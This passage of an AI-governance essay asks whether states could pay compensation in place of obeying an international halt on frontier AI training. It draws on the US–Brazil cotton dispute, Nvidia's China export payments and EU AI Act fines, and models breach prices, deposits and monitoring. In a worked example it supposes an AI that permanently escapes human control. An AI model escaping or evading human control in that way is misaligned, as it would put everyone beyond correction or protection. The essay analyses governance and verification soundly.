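It is unclear whether the companies ever paid the 15%. Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly warned that giving the government a share of the sales had no legal basis, and the administration then devised a tariff, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Intellectualist. Chips made abroad for Chinese customers would pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% import tariff on them.

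The US government approved far more sales than the companies seem to have made. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the total in its title, and Cameron puts the number of H200s at nearly 580,000. But the licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that a US commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China.

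China was also restricting the trade. By August it had let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s, approving them case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The tariff applies only to chips that companies ship, so it has probably raised little money.

The arrangement now appears dormant, at least for Nvidia. On 17 November, a day after the United States issued new export rules, the company said it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Technopolis News is a small outlet, but Nvidia's filing of the same day supports the report. The company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue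 $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia would still pay 25% on its newer Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale on those terms.

The exports were under a property rule because the government could refuse a licence and agreed the price with the seller, without an arbitrator. Nvidia was also buying permission in advance, whereas the United States paid Brazil after breaking a rule. Washington could sell the permission without other countries' consent because the restriction was its own law, not a promise to them.

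### Fines and orders under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, authorizes both fines and the removal of AI from the market. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Act's original text, this power applies from 2 August 2026. For practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, Article 99 raises the maximum to 7% or €35 million.

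Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to do so can be fined under Article 101.

A provider that pays the fine must still comply, since no provision of the Act treats payment as permission to continue the violation. The authorities must also consider how long the violation has lasted when they set the amount. A provider can sometimes avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the matter, but the provider cannot offer money instead.

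A company could still disobey and pay the fine. If its turnover were €100 billion, the fine would be up to €3 billion, which might be less than it earned from the model. Pauwelyn described the same gap between a strict duty and its limited enforcement.

The Act also sets no ceiling on training. An order to withdraw a model applies to the European market, so a company could obey it and keep training the model.

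## Whether payment could stand in for an AI halt

No one appears to have published a proposal to let states pay compensation instead of complying with an AI halt. The closest work concerns deposits that a government would lose if it broke a promise about AI. Except for points credited to named authors, the argument below is new and relies on an analogy with the trade cases. The figures in the worked example are invented.

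### What made the cotton payment possible

Five features of the cotton dispute let the United States pay Brazil and carry on with most of its programmes:

1. Brazil was a known victim and could retaliate against American exporters.
2. Arbitrators could estimate the harm afterwards from cotton prices and harvests.
3. The United States could easily afford the payment.
4. Money could repair the harm, because Brazil's growers had lost income.
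5. Other governments went on keeping their own trade promises while the subsidies continued.

Payment was an imperfect remedy even in the WTO case. West African growers were harmed too, but their governments had no right to retaliate, and the two sides disagreed about nearly every assumption behind the estimate used to set the award. But mistakes in the estimate could cost only money and put nobody's safety at risk. If the award was $25 million a year too high, the United States overpaid by that amount.

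### Three training runs

Suppose a halt caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose. It also requires the parties to stop all frontier training once they declare that AI has reached an agreed capability trigger. Three companies then break the rules. One exceeds the cap by 5%, and its model proves harmless. Another continues a large run after the declaration but keeps the model secure. The third trains an AI that permanently escapes human control.

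| Condition | 5% over the cap, harmless | Continued past the trigger, model secure | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known victim that can retaliate | Every party has a claim, but none has suffered a loss | Every party, though few could respond effectively | Perhaps nobody could respond |
| Harm measurable afterwards | The harm is zero, though the risk was real | No agreed value for a lost lead or an added risk | No |
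| Violator able to pay | Yes | Perhaps too easily | No |
| Harm that money can repair | Yes, if there is any | Only in part | No |
| Others keep their promises | Probably, if overruns are rare | Doubtful | Too late to matter |

The small overrun comes closest to the cotton case, but the comparison fails when someone tries to measure the harm. If the run turned out to be harmless, compensation equal to the harm would be zero, even though the company could not have been sure in advance that the run was safe. A sensible charge would therefore depend on the risk the company took. Such a charge resembles a speeding fine more than compensation, and the company would still have to stop after paying it, just as a fined driver still has to slow down.

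A right to continue for a fee would also raise the cap. If companies could always pay to train a model 5% larger than the largest so far, the effective limit would double after 15 such runs.

Payment could not make up for a training run past the trigger, mainly because the run undermines the other parties' promises to halt. Each party stopped training because the others did, so the duty is interdependent, as in a disarmament treaty. The run also gives the violator a more capable model, which might help it with weapons, cyberattacks or further AI research. Its rivals cannot be sure that the model will stay secure or that the violator won't train further.

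The damage from breaking an AI halt also couldn't be measured reliably. The cotton arbitrators could look up the world price of cotton, but there is no market price for a six-month lead in AI or for an added chance of catastrophe. The violator might also find the payment too easy to make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today might seem trivial to a state that has such AI.

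Permanent loss of control over AI meets none of the conditions for compensation. Money could not undo it, and there might be no functioning government left to pay or be paid. The violating country would probably be among the victims. A charge for this kind of harm has to be due while the harm is still only a possibility.

### A price for the risk

The theory of efficient breach can handle a risk of harm by charging for the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. With the usual adjustment for undetected violations, the formula becomes:

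price = harm × chance of harm ÷ chance of detection

Here are some invented numbers for a state that is thinking of continuing a run past the trigger.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| The state's gain from the breach | $500 billion |
| Harm to other countries if the run goes wrong | $100 trillion |
| Chance that it goes wrong | 1% |
| Chance that others detect the run | 50% |
| The most the state could pay | $5 trillion |

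The expected harm is $1 trillion and the state has an even chance of having to pay, so the price is $2 trillion, due as soon as others detect the run. The state therefore expects to pay $1 trillion, which is more than it would gain, so it complies. If the gain were $1.5 trillion, the state would go ahead, and under the theory that would be the right choice, even though the run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

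The harm in this example is somewhat less than a year of world output, and $5 trillion is roughly what the US federal government collects in a year. The next table keeps the harm the same and changes the two probabilities.

| Chance of harm | Price if the chance of detection is 50% | Price if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 2.5% | $5 trillion | $25 trillion |
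| 10% | $20 trillion | $100 trillion |

With these figures, the state cannot afford the price if the chance of harm is more than one-twentieth of the chance of detection. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. That estimate covers all AI development, so a single run would normally carry less risk, but a run that crossed a declared danger threshold might account for much of the total.

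This state can't be made to pay more than $5 trillion, so setting the price any higher has no effect on it. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected payment is at most $2.5 trillion. A breach worth $3 trillion to it is therefore still worthwhile, even when the expected harm to others is $10 trillion.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what they owe "judgment-proof". Posner and Sykes note that contract law gives the victim some leverage over such a party, because the victim may stop performing its own side of the bargain. Under an AI halt, the victim would do this by resuming training, which adds to the danger.

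The estimate of the harm could also be challenged on almost any ground. Suppose the worst outcome is the death of 8 billion people, and the arbitrators value each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of safety regulators in rich countries. The harm is then $8,000 trillion, and a price equal to the expected harm passes $5 trillion once the chance of that outcome exceeds about 0.06%.

The two sides would disagree just as much about the probability of losing control of an AI. If the violator put it at 0.1% and its accuser at 10%, their prices would differ by a factor of 100. In the cotton case, Brazil's claim for the payments to farmers was about 34 times the American figure, but the arbitrators could test both against data. In an AI dispute, arbitrators would have no record of past losses of control.

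The chance of detection may also fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other parts of enforcement as dangerous training runs need less computing power. Each improvement in training methods could therefore raise the price needed to deter a breach.

### What a price would offer

Pricing still has some attractions. Governments may be more willing to join a treaty if they know what leaving would cost. Finke expects signatories to want a plausible exit, because governments are likely to change their views on AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other subjects. Finke adds that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

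Governments can also know in advance what leaving a halt agreement would involve if it requires a long notice period and the surrender of large chip clusters. Unlike a payment, these requirements reduce what a government can do after it leaves.

Minor breaches also need a proportionate response. A monitoring device may report a mismatch because somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a deliberate violation. But if cheats can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of detection deters them less.

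Several researchers have suggested milder responses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses graded responses to ambiguous cases, from requests for clarification to temporary pauses in computing and partial penalties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical small data centres in sealed shipping containers that report continuously to inspectors. A container that lost contact for more than a set number of seconds would automatically have to come in for inspection. A modest charge for late declarations or small overruns would fit well with these measures, as long as the run also had to stop.

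The objection that a government may break a ban with no buyout price is harder to answer. The United States, for example, has kept its gambling restrictions despite a WTO ruling against them. If a great power is going to train the model anyway, the other countries would rather receive $2 trillion and keep inspectors on site than have neither.

This argument covers only what should happen after a breach. But a government that knows it can pay compensation afterwards has more reason to break the halt, and its competitors have to decide how to respond before they receive any money.

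### The competitor that resumes

Posner and Sykes describe many treaties as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each government would gain by cheating if the others did not respond, but it keeps its promise because they would stop keeping theirs. This works only if the relationship has no known end and governments care enough about the future. A breach of an AI halt could remove both conditions if it gave the violator a lasting advantage.

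*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models the problem as a pause between two AI powers, either of which can secretly resume development. Gan gives each country an illustrative score for every outcome, combining its chance of avoiding catastrophe, its share of strategic control and its costs.

| Outcome | Country that breaks the pause | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
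| One advances and the other waits | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A country that discovers the breach in time will restart its own programme, since it scores 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. The restart cuts the violator's score from 3.2 to 1.0. Because this loss is so large, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating.

In Gan's game, the other country can only restart or wait. If the violator could also pay it to wait, and the scores were treated as money, both would gain from a deal. Together they score 3.8 if one country advances alone and 2.0 if they race. If they split the gain equally, the violator pays 1.3 and each ends up with 1.9. The United States and Brazil made a similar bargain in 2010, avoiding a costly round of retaliation and sharing the benefit.

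A government deciding whether to cheat would anticipate this deal. Getting caught would now leave it with a payoff of 1.9 instead of 1.0, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 54%. On Gan's figures, enough monitoring to achieve that would lower each country's payoff by about 1.74 from the first day. The halt is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so the prospect of a buyout would keep both from agreeing to it, even though the buyout makes sense after a breach.

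The deal would also be hard to enforce. Brazil could cancel its agreement with 21 days' notice and raise tariffs, which would have hurt the United States as much in 2013 as in 2010. A country paid to pause its AI development would fall further behind every month, so by the time the payments stopped, it might have no effective way to respond.

The competitor might not resume AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest, though the room for one currently looks limited. A government that expected disaster no matter who built superintelligence would have little reason to join the race, and just as little to accept compensation, since money would not protect it from the disaster.

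### What a month of delay is worth

A halt gives countries time, so the arbitrators would have to decide what lost time is worth, and that value changes during the halt. In Gan's scenario, both countries' capabilities stay frozen while their stocks of chips keep growing. A lagging country needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it cheats two years into the halt, which leaves the leader far less time to react.

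A price fixed when the treaty was signed would therefore become too low, whereas the fixed cotton award probably became too high.

Time also has value because researchers can use it to make later AI safer. Under Gan's assumptions, each month of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of development by about 8%. Gan chose the inputs to fit a published scenario, so an arbitrator could not use this figure as evidence. Progress might also vary from month to month, with some months producing a breakthrough and others nothing.

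A violator could even claim that its breach had benefited the world. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt gives up benefits from more capable AI, and a government that developed a new medicine with a forbidden model would surely count the lives it saved against any harm it had caused. The cotton arbitrators faced a smaller version of this problem when they counted growers' losses but left out the gains to mills and shoppers. In an AI case, the decision whether to count such gains could determine whether the breach was considered harmful at all.

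### Whom a violator would pay

In the cotton dispute the recipient and the sum were clear, because Brazil had brought the case and arbitrators had worked out its share of the loss. If a country broke an AI halt, every other party would have a claim, and people in countries outside the agreement would bear some of the risk too.

In practice, a violator would probably pay the state most able to respond. If China broke the halt, it would have more reason to satisfy the United States than Kenya. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States could even raise the cap together, which would give their private bargain legal form. Without such a change, one recipient could not release the violator, because every other party could still demand that the training stop.

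Paying every party would create an extreme form of the hold-up problem, because all of them would have to consent. Some governments might refuse at any price. Those that accepted could consent to the risk only for their own people, but a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries.

A common fund would solve the practical problem of where to send the money. It could pay for inspections or safety research, which might reduce the danger a little. But the treaty would have to state that paying into the fund ended the duty to halt, which would turn the halt into a tax. The $2 trillion in the example comes to $250 for each person alive. It is hard to see who could accept that on everyone's behalf as compensation for a 1% chance of catastrophe.

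### Paying states to join and to stay

Money could do more good if it went to the states that comply with the halt. Posner and Sykes explain that international agreements often need such side payments because a treaty can benefit the world as a whole and still leave some countries worse off. The payment is usually a concession on another subject. On one common account, developing countries agreed at the WTO to protect foreign patents and copyrights in return for better access to rich countries' textile markets.

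The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation for the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes sharing AI resources with states that are not at the forefront. It also describes a plan for certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would penalize states for staying out.

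Cash, medicines or access to a supervised AI service would be safer rewards for a halt on training than AI chips, which the receiver could misuse. Harack and colleagues think states could verify chip transfers about as well as they verify transfers of civilian nuclear technology, but some risk of misuse would always remain. Regular instalments would also work better than one large sum, because the payer can stop them after a breach.

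Such payments could tempt a government to start a threatening project to be paid for ending it. Offering equal terms to all states with similar capabilities would reduce that temptation, but the states with the most advanced AI would still give up the most and could reasonably ask for more.

Money may be best spent on monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause remains worth keeping for just under 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries are willing to spend. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. A rich country that paid part of a reluctant partner's monitoring bill would extend the pause, whereas compensation paid by a violator would help to end it.

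### Deposits

A government could also hand over assets when it joins the agreement and lose them if it cheats. Losing the deposit would not entitle it to keep cheating. The expected loss only has to exceed the gain from cheating, so nobody needs to put a value on the harm. In the worked example, if cheating would gain a government $500 billion and has a 50% chance of being detected, the deposit must exceed $1 trillion.

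No government has deposited anything like a trillion dollars. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann 2025) finds two precedents that are similar in form. Iran deposited $3.95 billion in today's money under its 1981 settlement with the United States, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 to have sanctions lifted. A trillion dollars is more than 200 times the Libyan deposit. Both deposits helped to settle old disputes, while a deposit for an AI halt would have to guarantee future behaviour.

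Lehmann mainly examines a proposal to enforce treaties automatically with contracts on a blockchain, a shared digital record of transactions. Lehmann concludes that the software would still need a trusted third party to report a violation and that an ordinary deposit would have fewer drawbacks. Choosing that third party would be difficult for an AI halt. If the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, neither would ever lose its deposit.

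Patell and Guest consider deposits for a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They see three difficulties:

- **When to return the deposit.** If the treaty sets a date, a state can wait until it has its money back and then break its promise.
- **How large to make it.** A sum big enough to deter a state with powerful AI may be too big for any government to accept.
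- **How to keep it safe.** A state with powerful AI might be able to take the deposit back by force.

As one answer to the first difficulty, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely as long as it kept its promise, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

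Chips would suit a halt particularly well, because a state that lost them would find it harder to continue the forbidden training. It would be better for the host to destroy the chips than to keep them, because a host that stood to gain thousands of advanced chips would have a reason to make false accusations and could use them to start its own project.

### Fees for permitted training

Governments could also tax the training that the halt allows and use the money to pay inspectors. Paying this tax would not give anyone the right to exceed the cap. At 10 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer would owe $100,000 for a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and $1,000 for a run of 10²² FLOP.

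Writers on AI taxes have mostly had aims other than replacing a halt. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey taxes on AI, including charges on specific activities, as ways to correct harm, share gains more fairly and pay for regulation. They warn that the taxed activity may be hard to measure and that companies may move it elsewhere. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a charge on the use of AI models, collected where the customer is. They also discuss why a tax on computing operations might be better, and how to stop the leading AI powers from vetoing either tax.

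A halt would remove some of these obstacles. Inspectors would already be recording how much computing power each large run used, and a company could not escape the fee by moving to another country in the agreement. It might still move to a country outside the agreement, as it might to avoid the cap.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits to use computing power, intended to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help academics and small companies. Training runs don't add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do, since one run of 10²⁵ FLOP may produce a far more dangerous model than ten separate runs of 10²⁴. If ten countries could sell their allowances to one buyer, the buyer could train the model that the halt was meant to prevent. Companies could safely trade the right to carry out a permitted run only if they couldn't combine several such rights to carry out a larger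 one.
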